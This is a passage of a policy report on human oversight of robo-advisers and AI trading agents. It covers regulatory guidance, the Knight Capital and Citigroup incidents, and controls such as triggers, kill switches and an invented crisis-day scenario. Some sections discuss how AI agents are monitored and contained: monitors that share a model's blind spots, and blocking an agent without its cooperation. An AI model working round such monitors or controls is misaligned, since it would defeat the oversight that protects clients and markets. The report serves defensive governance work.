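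Reviewing the record afterwards can settle a dispute or reveal a badly worded instruction, but it doesn't help a client who has minutes to decide whether to let the agent continue. One consortium member thought that as firms use more AI, errors may become hard to detect, and that firms may need to monitor a system's individual components in real time rather than its output. A private client cannot monitor an agent in this way.

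### What British officials expect

Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, addressed the wider problem in *Agents of change*, a speech at the European Central Bank's Sintra forum on 30 June 2026. She argued that regulatory frameworks were not built with autonomous agents in mind, and that relying on a human in the loop for every action was "unlikely to be realistic" (Breeden, 2026). The arithmetic above supports her second point for a firm with many accounts, but the point is weaker for a client who trades twice a month and can easily spare a minute to approve each order.

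Breeden also raised the possibility of controls that would limit or stop trading across the whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown, though as an idea to explore through simulations, not a firm proposal. Nobody would need to understand the agents to use a market-wide stop, but it would also block sound trades, including sales by people who urgently need cash, as Betterment's halt did on a much smaller scale.

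The AI Consortium had discussed similar difficulties in February. Members thought that agents might decide too quickly for a kill switch or circuit breaker to work as intended. Some worried that a kill switch might itself cause damage, for example by shutting down a system that payments depend on. For certain high-risk uses, they suggested circuit breakers that a firm defines beforehand. Such a control could act faster than a person, but someone would still have to choose the trigger without having seen agents in a real crash.

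So far, professional firms seem more cautious than some private clients. Breeden said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, and consortium members had the same impression of financial firms generally. This evidence is limited, because Breeden relied on a review of practitioners' views and the consortium members gave their own opinions. Both spoke before Robinhood and Interactive Brokers widened their services in the autumn, and Breeden warned that the situation could change quickly.

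Still, the pattern is plausible, because a trading firm that hands a large portfolio to an agent risks its own capital and has to answer to a regulator, whereas a client with $1,700 in a separate account may regard it as an experiment. The small sums limit the damage for now, but they also mean that neither clients nor brokers have learned how these agents behave when they manage large sums.

### Who is responsible

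Robinhood states that it does not control, supervise or audit the AI agents that clients connect to their accounts. Its terms make clients responsible for an agent's trades and require them to review account activity, monitor positions and ensure that the agent is working as intended. Robinhood warns in the same terms that AI-driven strategies may be "difficult to monitor or stop in real time", so clients may struggle to provide the oversight it requires. Interactive Brokers also holds clients responsible for every order. NinjaTrader's *Safety & Disclosures* tells users to check an agent's intentions before authorising it and to watch the account while it is connected.

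This arrangement makes some sense for a client who builds an agent, chooses its model and writes its strategy. The broker may not know what the agent is meant to do, and a client who insists on using one can reasonably bear the risk. The arrangement makes less sense when the broker supplies the agent in an app it promotes to beginners.

Roberts reports that Robinhood does not consider hosting agents to be financial advice, and likens a client who acts on an agent's suggestions to one who asks a friend or looks online. But an agent can place the order itself, which a friend usually does not do. Robinhood also chooses which models to offer, builds the tools they use and runs the account. In support of Robinhood's view, the client still decides on the strategy and can require approval for every trade. Roberts considers it unclear who would be legally liable if something went wrong.

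Who is in charge of an account determines who pays for an AI agent's mistakes. Two Sigma had a duty to look after its clients' money, and it repaid their losses. If a broker is right that its client is the only person in charge, a client whose agent misreads an instruction has no adviser to hold to that duty. The client might try to recover the loss from the company that made the language model, but would first have to show that the model, rather than the instruction, was at fault.

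A robo-adviser that used an agent to manage clients' portfolios could not rely on the same argument, because its clients would have hired the adviser to make the decisions. Interactive Brokers does not offer Autonomous Trading for adviser-managed, joint or retirement accounts. This exclusion keeps agents away from much of the money people can least afford to lose, but also from the professionals who might be best able to supervise them.

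## What regulators require of firms

A robo-adviser owes its clients the same basic duties as a human adviser, but few regulators have explained what those duties mean for a program that trades by itself. Australia and Singapore have written guides for robo-advisers. The United States and the European Union mostly apply general rules for investment firms, and the United Kingdom relies heavily on holding individual managers responsible. Most of the detailed texts are guidance, so a firm that departs from them doesn't automatically break the law, but it will have more trouble showing that it met the underlying duty.

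### Two guides written for robo-advisers

The more detailed guide is *Providing digital financial product advice to retail clients* (Regulatory Guide 255), which the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) published in 2016. Its last amendments, in March 2022, were minor.

ASIC expects a firm to have at least one person who understands the algorithm in general terms and at least one who can thoroughly review its advice. They may be different people, and ASIC doesn't expect every firm to understand the code. Somebody at the firm must understand the "rationale, risks and rules" behind the algorithm, even if another company built it. A bank that bought its algorithm from a supplier, as UBS and Wells Fargo did from SigFig, could not rely on the supplier's engineers to meet this standard in Australia.

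This requirement is easy to apply to a fixed 60/40 portfolio. It is much less clear how a firm that uses a neural network can meet it, because nobody can state the rules the network follows. The firm might argue that its staff know the training data, the objective and the conditions in which the network fails. ASIC's guide doesn't settle whether that knowledge is enough, and the documentation it describes includes decision trees and decision rules.

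ASIC also expects firms to have a written test plan, to test robustly before launch and regularly afterwards, and to have a qualified person review a sample of the advice. If a fault affects 1% of accounts, a reviewer who checks 200 accounts at random has an 87% chance of seeing it at least once. The same review in a calm year would miss a fault that appears only when shares fall 20% in a month.

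The firm should control changes to the algorithm, keep records of them for seven years, and prevent unauthorised access. Two Sigma's open database would have fallen well short of this. The firm should also be able to suspend its advice if it detects an error in the algorithm likely to cause clients a loss or break the law.

ASIC's last expectation is about suspending advice, which does not necessarily stop trades. A service could stop recommending portfolios to new clients while its program kept rebalancing existing clients' accounts. Firms that manage individual portfolios in Australia may also need a separate authorisation, with requirements beyond Guide 255.

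Australian law sets training standards for people who give financial advice, but these don't apply to software, so ASIC requires at least one of a robo-advice firm's responsible managers to meet them. That manager may still know little about how an optimiser behaves in a crash.

ASIC also raises the question of who pays if one faulty algorithm harms thousands of clients, which the other texts mostly leave out. Firms must usually carry insurance, and some policies treat all losses from one fault as a single claim. In a hypothetical case, 40,000 clients lose $500 each, a total of $20 million, and the policy pays up to $5 million per claim after the firm pays the first $10,000. The insurer pays $5 million if it treats the losses as one claim, but nothing if it treats them as 40,000 claims, because each loss is below $10,000.

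The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued its guidelines in October 2018. *MAS issues guidelines for providers of digital advisory services* (Hamblin, 2018) explains that the guidelines make the board and senior managers ultimately responsible for the algorithm. These managers must make sure the firm has staff with the expertise to develop and review its methods, and must appoint people to approve changes. The firm should test the algorithm before launch and whenever it makes changes.

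Much of the testing concerns the client's questionnaire. The Monetary Authority of Singapore wants firms to run hypothetical answers through the program and check that it assigns the right risk class and portfolio each time. These tests would catch the faults outside auditors found in American questionnaires, but they don't show how the portfolio will trade when markets fall.

MAS requires more disclosure to clients about human intervention than ASIC does. A firm must disclose in writing when it might override the algorithm or temporarily halt the service, and must tell clients about significant adjustments to the algorithm. Betterment's critics had asked for similar disclosure after its halt in 2016. A proposal that OpenGov Asia described in 2017 also included, as a minimum control, suspending advice when a firm finds an error or bias.

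According to Fintech News Singapore's *MAS Issues Guidelines to Facilitate Provision of Digital Advisory Services*, MAS lets robo-advisers qualify for a fund management licence without the usual corporate track record if they meet other safeguards. One of these is an independent audit after the first year. The audit is useful, but a service that opened in a calm year would be audited before it had faced a crash.

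Bahrain's central bank, the CBB, later combined elements of both guides. Its *DA-2 Algorithm Governance* (2019) repeats several of ASIC's expectations almost word for word, including the one on suspending advice. It adds that a firm should suspend advice to a client whose questionnaire answers conflict. The CBB's *DA-4.1 Ongoing Disclosure* (2019) requires the same notice about overrides and halts as Singapore's guidelines. The European Securities and Markets Authority, which coordinates the EU's market regulators, also has a list very similar to ASIC's in its guidelines on suitable advice. The faults in ASIC's list therefore matter outside Australia too.

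### The United States

American investment advisers must have written compliance policies, review them every year and appoint a chief compliance officer. In 2017 guidance, SEC staff suggested that a robo-adviser's policies cover testing its code before launch and periodically afterwards, monitoring how the code performs, overseeing any outside company that develops it, and telling clients about changes that could materially affect their portfolios. The staff also suggested warning clients that an algorithm might rebalance without regard to market conditions. These are the staff's views and not a rule, so the SEC would have to base a case on advisers' general duties.

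In November 2021 the SEC's examiners reported on their inspections of robo-advisers and other firms that advise clients online. Nearly all the firms had received letters listing deficiencies. Some had no written procedures for supervising their automated platforms, which the examiners thought increased the risk of unintended results from coding errors or code that could not handle unusual market conditions. Some did not test whether the platform's advice suited clients' objectives.

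The letters sent to nearly all the firms also covered advertising and disclosure, so they do not show that nearly every firm had a dangerous algorithm. The missing procedures are more worrying, because a firm that has never written down who monitors the program is unlikely to work it out in the first hour of a crash.

In July 2023, the SEC proposed a stricter rule covering almost any technology that predicts or guides investment behaviour. Firms would have had to eliminate or neutralise conflicts of interest that put the firm ahead of its clients. They would also have had to evaluate and test each technology before using it and periodically afterwards. This duty would have applied even to black-box models, so some opaque models might have become unusable.

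The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, along with 13 others. The industry had objected that its definition of covered technology was broad enough to include simple spreadsheets. The withdrawal has a limited effect on oversight in a crisis, because the proposal concerned conflicts of interest, and a program may sell at the bottom of a crash without any such conflict. But American regulators lost their most direct means of forcing firms to examine opaque models before clients' money depends on them.

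### Whether European trading rules cover a robo-adviser

The EU's strictest controls are in Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which covers investment firms that engage in algorithmic trading. A firm must have a kill function that can immediately cancel all its unexecuted orders. While its algorithms are trading, the trader in charge and an independent risk function must monitor them in real time, with alerts within five seconds of a problem. Compliance staff need at least a general understanding of the algorithms and must be able to use the kill function themselves or reach someone who can.

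A person designated by senior managers must authorise each launch or substantial update. The firm must also record when it made each material change, who made it and who approved it, which is information that Two Sigma's managers lacked.

The kill function in the regulation cancels open orders but, unlike a full kill switch, doesn't block new ones, so a faulty program could send the same orders again a second later. Other provisions partly reduce this risk by requiring limits on the price, value and volume of orders. A strategy must also shut off after executing a set number of times and stay off until a staff member turns it back on.

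These rules may or may not cover a robo-adviser that only rebalances funds. EU law defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer automatically determines features of an order, such as whether to place it and its timing, price or quantity, with little or no human intervention. A program that decides by itself to buy $440 of a stock ETF fits that definition, even if it trades rarely and slowly. The firm may still be covered if a person approves the day's orders in one batch, because the test is whether the system makes decisions at any stage.

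The definition fits less well if the service uses ordinary mutual funds. Investors buy these from the fund company at a price set once a day, so there are no exchange orders to cancel. Many robo-advisers also send their ETF orders through a partner bank or broker. The partner must then control its own execution algorithms, but the robo-adviser's program still decides what to trade and how much. The regulation has no explicit rule for that arrangement, so a careful firm would ask its supervisor in advance.

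Even a firm that is clearly covered could pass the required annual stress test without learning much about how its systems would perform in a crash. The test must use twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. Suppose a service with 500,000 accounts sent at most 20,000 orders a day in a calm half-year. It would test its systems with 40,000 orders a day. A crash that made every account rebalance, with one sale and one purchase each, would produce a million orders before the firm combined them. The test also measures only whether the systems can handle the load, not whether the trades make sense.

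| | Australia: Guide 255 | Singapore: 2018 guidelines | United States: adviser rules and 2017 guidance | EU: algorithmic trading rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who understands the model | At least one person, in general terms | Staff able to develop and review it | Nothing specific | Compliance staff, in general terms |
| Testing | Before launch and regularly afterwards | Before launch and after changes | Before launch and periodically (suggested) | Before launch or a substantial update, plus a yearly stress test |
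| Monitoring | Timely review of the advice | Continuing oversight of performance | Performance after launch (suggested) | In real time |
| Power to stop | Suspend advice after a harmful error | Disclose when the firm may halt | Disclose when the firm may halt (suggested) | Cancel all open orders at once |
| Records | Changes over seven years | Design and development documents | General business records | Who made and approved each material change |
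| Responsible person | A manager with an adviser's training | Board and senior managers | Chief compliance officer | Whoever authorises each launch |

### The AI Act leaves out portfolio management

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act addresses problems that also arise with robo-advisers. It requires that people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, and stop it safely. It also mentions automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much, which the experiments with radiologists measured.

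But Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems, and portfolio management is not on the Act's list of those systems. The financial uses on the list are assessing individuals' creditworthiness and setting the terms of life and health insurance. The Act therefore requires human oversight of a bank's model that decides on a €500 loan, but not of a model that manages someone's life savings. The list focuses on access to essential services and on fundamental rights, and a large investment loss does not fit easily under either.

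A typical robo-adviser might not count as AI under the EU AI Act. The Act's introductory text excludes systems that only carry out rules people wrote, such as a service that maintains a fixed 60/40 portfolio. The duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027. They won't apply to portfolio models unless the EU adds such models to the list of high-risk systems.

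### Banks and senior managers in the United Kingdom

British banks are subject to a more complete set of model rules than most robo-advisers. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, set out these rules in supervisory statement SS1/23, in force since May 2024. Under its five principles, a bank should list its models and rank them by importance, govern them properly, develop and use them soundly, have independent staff validate them, and limit the damage when a model performs badly, for example by adjusting its output or restricting its use.

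In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026) says the principles apply to any technology but deliberately include factors relevant to AI. In October 2025 the PRA discussed them with chief risk officers from some of the largest firms it supervises, covering topics such as explainability and independent validation. The Bank planned to build on the principles in 2026.

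SS1/23, the Prudential Regulation Authority's supervisory statement on model risk management, applies only to banks, building societies and large investment firms that have permission to use their own models to calculate capital. A bank that offers a robo-adviser may have to manage its portfolio model under SS1/23, but an independent robo-adviser with an identical model does not.

Since December 2019, the rules on senior managers have covered nearly all British investment firms, including robo-advisers. When a firm breaks a rule, the regulator can act against the senior manager responsible for that part of the business if it can show that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. A manager who left a warning like the one at Two Sigma in 2019 unanswered for years would have a poor defence.

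Reasonable steps are harder to define when the manager cannot understand how the model makes decisions. A manager might be expected to commission independent tests, limit the size of trades or refuse to use the model. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the Financial Conduct Authority to explain by the end of the year how much assurance senior managers need about AI. Until they know, managers have a strong reason to document their decisions, because they are personally liable, but little guidance on how to make them. Personal liability may also make them hesitate to halt trading, since clients who lose money because of a halt could complain too.

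### New guidance for AI

In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of financial regulators from 24 countries and jurisdictions, proposed 12 "sound practices" for financial firms that use AI. Four cover governance, six cover risks from the development of AI to its use, and two cover cyber and supplier risks. The FSB strongly encouraged boards to refer to the practices but did not intend them as an international standard. *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (FSB, 2026) also states that FSB decisions are not binding.

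The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* describes the draft's recommendations as shaped by the limits of what people can review at scale. Software can monitor more orders than a person can, but if the monitor and the agent run on the same language model, they may miss the same problems. Even models from different companies made similar errors in the trading experiments by Ross and colleagues.

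Industry groups wanted the practices to stay flexible. Parent (2026), replying for the Global Financial Markets Association, broadly agreed with the FSB's account of the risks but opposed turning the practices and case studies into prescriptive rules.

The FSB's final version, published on 15 October, was stricter about AI agents. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask for human approval. High-risk uses need more intensive oversight. The FSB leaves firms the difficult task of choosing triggers that won't overwhelm their staff with requests in a crash.

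The FSB also dropped advice to treat AI systems as "synthetic employees". It now tells firms that agents don't reason like humans and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. That is an improvement, because a manager who thinks of an agent as a junior colleague may expect it to notice an absurd instruction and question it. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes a further warning that an agent's behaviour can change when it gets new tools or prompts, so approving it once at launch would not be enough.

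The FSB asks for less explainability than BlackRock's managers did in 2018. Firms should choose more explainable systems where appropriate and feasible, or consider other controls to compensate, according to InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026), a Greek report on the FSB's final text. A firm could follow this advice and still use a neural network that nobody can interpret, as long as it limited what the network could do.

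Singapore has gone further than the FSB by setting dates. MAS consulted on AI guidelines from November 2025 to January 2026 and issued them on 7 October. The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* reports that the guidelines apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including AI from outside suppliers. A firm that cannot reduce a supplier's risks to an acceptable level should consider limiting, suspending or replacing the service.

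From October 2027, firms should keep an inventory of their AI systems. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* says the inventory should include each system's approved uses, its training data and the people accountable for it. The controls that matter most in a crisis, such as testing, monitoring and human oversight, come a year later. Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* gives the date as 7 October 2028. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) also plans to consult in 2027 on whether firms need more guidance on AI agents.

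### Are the existing rules enough?

The Treasury Committee accused British authorities of a "wait and see" approach to AI. Breeden rejected the charge on behalf of the Bank in a reply of 1 April 2026. She defended rules that set outcomes and apply to any technology, arguing that AI changes too quickly for detailed requirements. Many firms had told the Bank that they saw no regulatory barriers to using AI safely. That is a weak argument that the rules are adequate, since rules that are easy for firms to follow can still protect clients badly.

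A better argument for general duties is that they can cover failures nobody foresaw. The SEC's order against Two Sigma relied on an adviser's ordinary duty to its clients, without a special rule about model parameters. But the order came after the losses, and more than five years after the firm's staff first reported the weakness. A specific rule on access to live models might have made the firm act sooner.

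The Committee also complained that supervising firms individually can miss a shock that spreads between them. It wanted the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority to run stress tests for AI-driven market shocks. The events of August 2007 support this view, because a fund could have met every expectation in ASIC's guide and still lost a quarter of its capital in one week.

The Bank agreed that such tests are valuable, but none of the work it described yet requires a firm to show what its own model would do while others were selling. The Bank is studying scenarios for how AI investment might affect the economy, adding AI to its cyber and operational tests, and working with other authorities to simulate trading agents that herd. It also relies on meetings to learn about firms it does not regulate, which may include some of the funds most likely to crowd into the same trades.

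The Committee also wanted the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud companies as critical suppliers by the end of 2026, which would let regulators oversee them directly. The Treasury had designated none when the Bank replied. This oversight could provide a robo-adviser that rents its model with information the supplier might refuse to give a small customer.

Hilary Allen, a law professor at American University, wants regulators to intervene before a model is in use. *Driverless Finance* (Allen, 2020) compares financial algorithms with driverless cars, which developers test extensively because a mistake can hurt bystanders. A financial crisis also hurts bystanders, through unemployment and poverty. Allen therefore favours precaution, meaning that regulators should lean towards preventing serious harm even when they cannot say how likely it is.

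Allen suggests that regulators should approve financial algorithms before firms use them. Firms would not have to prove that their algorithms were safe, which Allen considers probably impossible. Regulators could also require every algorithm to account for rare but disastrous events. Allen worries most about learned models because they are opaque.

Approval would at least let one regulator compare many firms' models. A regulator who saw 20 similar applications could spot crowding that no individual firm could detect. But if firms learned which designs passed quickly, they might all submit similar ones, and approval would then produce the similarity that Allen fears.

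Model changes are a more practical difficulty, because firms often refit learned models and sometimes need an urgent fix, as Saxo did in March 2020. Regulators could approve the refitting procedure and allow exceptions for emergencies, but they would then be relying on the firm's own change control again.

Allen says the article is meant to counter enthusiasm for financial technology, not to give an even-handed account. Allen also notes that none of these businesses had been through a crisis. One came within weeks of publication, in March 2020, and most robo-advisers got through it without serious trouble. The case for approval is strong for leveraged funds that could bring down others. For a service that holds index funds without borrowing, the requirement to plan for rare disasters would provide most of the benefit at much lower cost.

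### How a compliant robo-adviser could still fail

Scalable Capital's experience in 2020 is a good test of these rules because the firm already did much of what they require. It had documented its method and simulated it over 18 years, and the program stayed within clients' limits. ASIC expects firms to suspend advice when they detect an error, but this would not have helped because the program was working as designed.

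A faulty price feed that triggers needless rebalancing exposes a similar weakness, because the error is strictly speaking in the data, not the algorithm. A sensible firm would stop trading anyway, but a junior employee might reasonably be unsure whether the procedure allows it.

ASIC expects firms to review their algorithms when market changes might make them out of date. This comes closest to covering Scalable's problem, but it suits a slow change better than a five-week crash, because the market would already have turned by the time a review finished.

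Apart from the EU's trading rules, the main regulatory texts for robo-advisers don't specify how quickly a firm must be able to stop its program. They also don't plainly require the firm to practise a halt, test the program against a sudden market fall and rebound, or decide beforehand what will happen to clients' accounts while the program is off. A firm could therefore satisfy an examiner with a well-written procedure that nobody had ever tried.

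The disclosure rules have a similar limit. Singapore and Bahrain require firms to tell clients in advance when they might halt the service, and Betterment's brochure now includes a comparable disclosure. A client who signed up three years before a crash is unlikely to remember it and would still need a message on the day.

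## How a firm can keep people able to step in

When a trading system at the American broker Knight Capital began sending faulty orders on 1 August 2012, the firm had no procedure for handling such a malfunction. The orders kept going out for about 45 minutes while staff searched for the cause, and the firm lost over $460 million. The SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), is the fullest account.

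Knight's system carried out other people's orders and did not choose investments, so it was neither a robo-adviser nor a portfolio model. But Knight's staff had to decide whether to stop a program before they understood what it was doing, and a robo-adviser's managers could face the same decision.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The faulty system was a router, which splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. Knight had installed new code on it over the previous few days, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and a setting in the new orders switched it on. The function used to stop trading once an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted how much of an order had been filled and did not retest the function, so the server now kept sending orders indefinitely.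 While processing 212 customer orders, the router made four million trades in 154 stocks.

Between 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that named the router and the old function. These emails could have warned staff, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Soon after the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Their monitoring screen did not display the limit, raise an alarm or block further orders, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

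The technology team then tried to repair the router while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which switched on the old function there as well. It was reasonable to suspect the new code, since the trouble had started on its first day, but they should have disconnected the router from the market before testing that guess. Knight was losing an average of about $10 million a minute. The SEC concluded that technology staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Knight paid a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013).

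### Knowing which model is running

A firm should keep a list of its live models that records each one's purpose, its owner, and the people who may operate or stop it. Almost the only expense is the staff time needed to keep the list current. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten trading firms and found that most had complete lists, though some did not name the people approved to operate each algorithm.

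Nobody seems to have measured whether such lists prevent losses, and Knight's experience suggests that a list alone does not. When Knight assessed its controls in 2011, it mostly listed them and confirmed that they worked, but did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. A useful list would also include retired models and functions that could still run.

Software should check every morning that the running version is the approved one. The lack of such a check contributed to combined losses of over $600 million at Knight and among Two Sigma's clients. At Knight, comparing the eight servers would have shown that one was different. The SEC thought that even a check by a second person could have prevented the episode.

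The firm should also keep the last approved version ready to run and test the switch back to it as carefully as it tests an update. Knight's attempt to go back made matters worse. The FSB warned in its June 2026 draft that returning to an earlier version can be difficult or impossible for some kinds of AI.

### Stress tests and a comparison model

Some of the firms in the FCA's review tested their algorithms on past crises, some on invented ones, and some on both. A robo-adviser needs both kinds of test, because Scalable Capital's simulated history contained no crash as fast as the one in 2020. The tests should include the orders the program would place, so that managers learn how much it would try to sell in a day and how long the market would need to absorb those sales. The firm can also use these figures to set its limits.

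Testing takes skilled staff and computing time. It can reveal a weakness, but the FCA did not report whether firms that tested more had smaller losses. A learned model may also behave differently in a crash unlike any in the tests. Some firms reduce this risk by sending a few small pilot trades before letting a new version trade fully.

Managers can check the live model against a simple comparison model that runs alongside it without trading. An analyst might be able to build one in a few weeks. It should use prices from a different source, because if both models use the same wrong price, their results may still match. The case for a comparison model rests mostly on reasoning, and the closest direct evidence is the SEC's criticism that Knight had no control to compare the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Such a control could have detected that 212 orders had become millions,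 even if the people who built it knew nothing about the old function.

### Triggers and the person who answers them

A trigger is a condition, set in advance, that slows or stops trading or calls a person. Triggers should act automatically, as an error at Citigroup's London trading business on 2 May 2022 shows. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), a trader meant to sell $58 million of shares but typed the figure into the wrong field, creating an order for $444 billion. A pop-up listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. The trader overrode every warning the system allowed traders to override.

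Limits that the trader could not override blocked $255 billion of the order. An algorithm spread the remaining $189 billion over the day, and other automatic controls suspended most of that. The trader cancelled the rest after 14 minutes, by which time Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion. It lost $48 million. Automatic limits and a slow trading pace clearly did more good than the warnings.

A trigger works only if it is set at the right level. Citigroup's $2 billion limit on each order was too high to be effective, and its London desk had no limit on the total, although the New York desk had used one since 2013. When the pandemic made markets volatile, the firm also loosened a control that suspended orders, and it had not reviewed that control since. If staff loosen a limit in a crisis, the change should expire on a set date unless somebody renews it.

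A firm also needs staff who act on alerts. At Citigroup, the team that monitored internal orders had handed over to another desk eight minutes before the error because of staff leave. The covering desk, which mainly watched clients' orders, passed on none of the alerts. A third team's system filtered out all but eight of the 284 information alerts, and that team sent its email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order. The FCA's penalty and a parallel one in the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) totalled about £62 million.

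A robo-adviser should have a named duty manager, and a deputy, who can freeze trading without asking anyone. Covering every trading day, allowing for staff holidays and illness, might take four trained people, which is probably the largest running cost of the arrangement. Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?* quotes a 2024 speech in which Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, said that "the buck stops with the manager". Hall also wanted managers to understand an algorithm's behaviour in more than a simplified way. That is difficult when the algorithm is a neural network, which is a good reason to give managers a comparison model.

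Supervisors in experiments often accepted a model's wrong answers. The software should therefore hold suspicious orders until the manager releases them, so that an inattentive manager delays a trade instead of letting it through.

### Four degrees of stopping

A firm will hesitate to turn everything off if its only other option is to leave its program on. Intermediate steps make it easier to act early.

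| Step | What it does | When to use it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow orders | Limits the program to a small share of market trading | The orders make sense but trading is expensive | Prices may move before the program finishes |
| Freeze rebalancing | Holds the program's own orders; deposits and withdrawals continue | Nobody can yet explain the orders | Accounts drift from their targets |
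| Fallback portfolio | Replaces the model with a simple allocation | The model or its data remain unreliable after a set deadline | Clients lose the model's forecasts, and the move may itself require trades |
| Kill switch | Cancels open orders and blocks new ones | The system is sending orders that nobody intended | Clients cannot sell, and some trades are left half finished |

A firm need not take the steps in order. Knight needed the kill switch immediately, but freezing rebalancing would have addressed most of Betterment's concerns in 2016.

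The Citigroup and Knight errors are good evidence for slowing orders and having a kill switch, respectively. The case for fallback portfolios is weaker because it relies more on reasoning than on recorded incidents. A good fallback is close to what clients already hold. If accounts have 60% in equities and the fallback has 30%, switching to it would mean selling half their equities during a market crisis.

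The controls should sit outside the model. Many firms in the FCA's review check orders on an internal server, so an order that breaks a limit cannot leave the firm. This matters especially for an AI agent, which may take hundreds of intermediate steps that nobody can follow in real time. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) notes that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control individual agents and groups of them. A firm should be able to block an agent's orders and withdraw its access without the agent's cooperation. The evidence from Knight and Citigroup shows that these controls can stop orders, but it concerns conventional software, so it does not show how an agent would respond to being blocked.

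### Drills, client messages and suppliers

In a drill, the firm plants a fault in a copy of its system and times how long staff take to notice it, freeze trading, cancel open orders and restart safely. Some drills should take place when the usual manager is on leave. A half-day exercise each quarter for ten people would take about 20 working days of staff time a year.

Bainbridge's work on rare emergencies supports having people practise stepping in, but there is little direct evidence from finance. The FCA's review discusses simulation tests of algorithms at some length but does not cover rehearsing a halt. According to the Bank of England, members of the AI Consortium have suggested wargaming as one way to explore how AI systems might behave under stress.

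Drills can cause accidents too. Knight ran a weekend test of its recovery systems in October 2011 and lost nearly $7.5 million because one trading desk mistakenly kept using the test data when the market opened on Monday. It then fixed that problem without considering more broadly how to stop erroneous orders, and the router failed ten months later. Firms should therefore run drills on separate computers and look for the general weakness behind any fault they find.

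Betterment's critics wanted the firm to message its clients in 2016. Such messages take almost no effort to send if staff write them beforehand. Staff should also include whether clients can still withdraw money.

A firm that rents its model needs a contract that suits an emergency. It should require the supplier to give notice of changes, keep the old version available for a set period, let the firm run its own tests, and provide a contact who answers during trading hours. In the FCA's review, firms that used other companies' algorithms relied on the supplier's simulation tests. The law firm Skadden's guide, *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), advises financial firms to strengthen their management of supplier risk. A small robo-adviser may lack the bargaining power to get all these terms, so its fallback portfolio should work without the supplier.

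### An invented day: a £1.6 billion sale

Suppose a British firm manages £8 billion for 200,000 clients, with 60% in equities. A neural network sets the percentage held in equities each morning. On Wednesday shares fall 3%, and on Thursday the network proposes cutting equities from 60% to 40%, which means selling £1.6 billion of them.

The firm's software holds the program's orders if they would sell more than £500 million in a day, or if the network's equity share differs from a comparison rule's by more than 10 percentage points. The comparison rule is the simplified value-at-risk formula from the Scalable Capital example, with a 15% limit and volatility estimated from the last 60 trading days. It uses prices from a second source.

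| Thursday | What happens | Who decides, and on what information |
|---|---|---|
| 06:30 | The network proposes the £1.6 billion sale. The comparison rule gives 56% in equities, a gap of 16 points. | Both triggers fire, and the software holds the orders and phones the duty manager. |
| 07:00 | The network's code and parameters match the approved version. Fed with the network's own price source, the comparison rule also gives 40%. | The duty manager suspects the prices and keeps the freeze. |
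| 08:00 | The market opens and shares fall further. Withdrawals continue. | The duty manager sends clients the prepared message and promises an update by noon. |
| 09:15 | An analyst finds one fund whose price appears to have halved. | The fund company's website confirms a two-for-one split, which the network's price source missed. |
| 10:00 | Engineers correct the price and rerun the network, which now proposes 55%. | The duty manager sees a gap of one point and a sale of £400 million, both within the limits. |
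| 10:30 | The program sells £20 million as a pilot. | The duty manager and the head of risk approve the restart together, after spreads have been near normal for half an hour. |
| 11:30 | The program starts selling the other £380 million, at no more than 10% of market trading. | The duty manager has compared the pilot's orders and prices with what the firm expected. |
| 15:20 | The program finishes. | The head of risk ends the freeze, and the firm tells clients. |

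The wrong price caused the same error in both models. In a two-for-one split, investors get twice as many units at half the price, so the value of their holding doesn't change. The fund made up 11% of the equity holdings. With the split missing from the data, it seemed to have fallen 51.5% on Wednesday instead of 3%, and equities as a whole seemed to have fallen 8.3%. That one false return raised the rule's volatility estimate from 16.3% to 22.8%, and its equity share fell from 56% to 40%.

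The duty manager could tell that the data were probably at fault by running the simple rule on both sets of prices, without having to understand the neural network. If the rule had given 56% on both, the manager would have suspected the network, and finding the fault would have taken longer.

The speed limit would have helped even if both triggers had failed. If the firm's equity funds trade £1 billion an hour, the program can sell only £100 million an hour, so selling the full £1.6 billion would take 16 hours, or nearly two trading days. The danger of a faster sale is hard to estimate, but Citigroup's mistaken sales of $1.4 billion coincided with a fall of just over 4% in a broad European share index within five minutes. That was on a British public holiday, when trading may have been thin.

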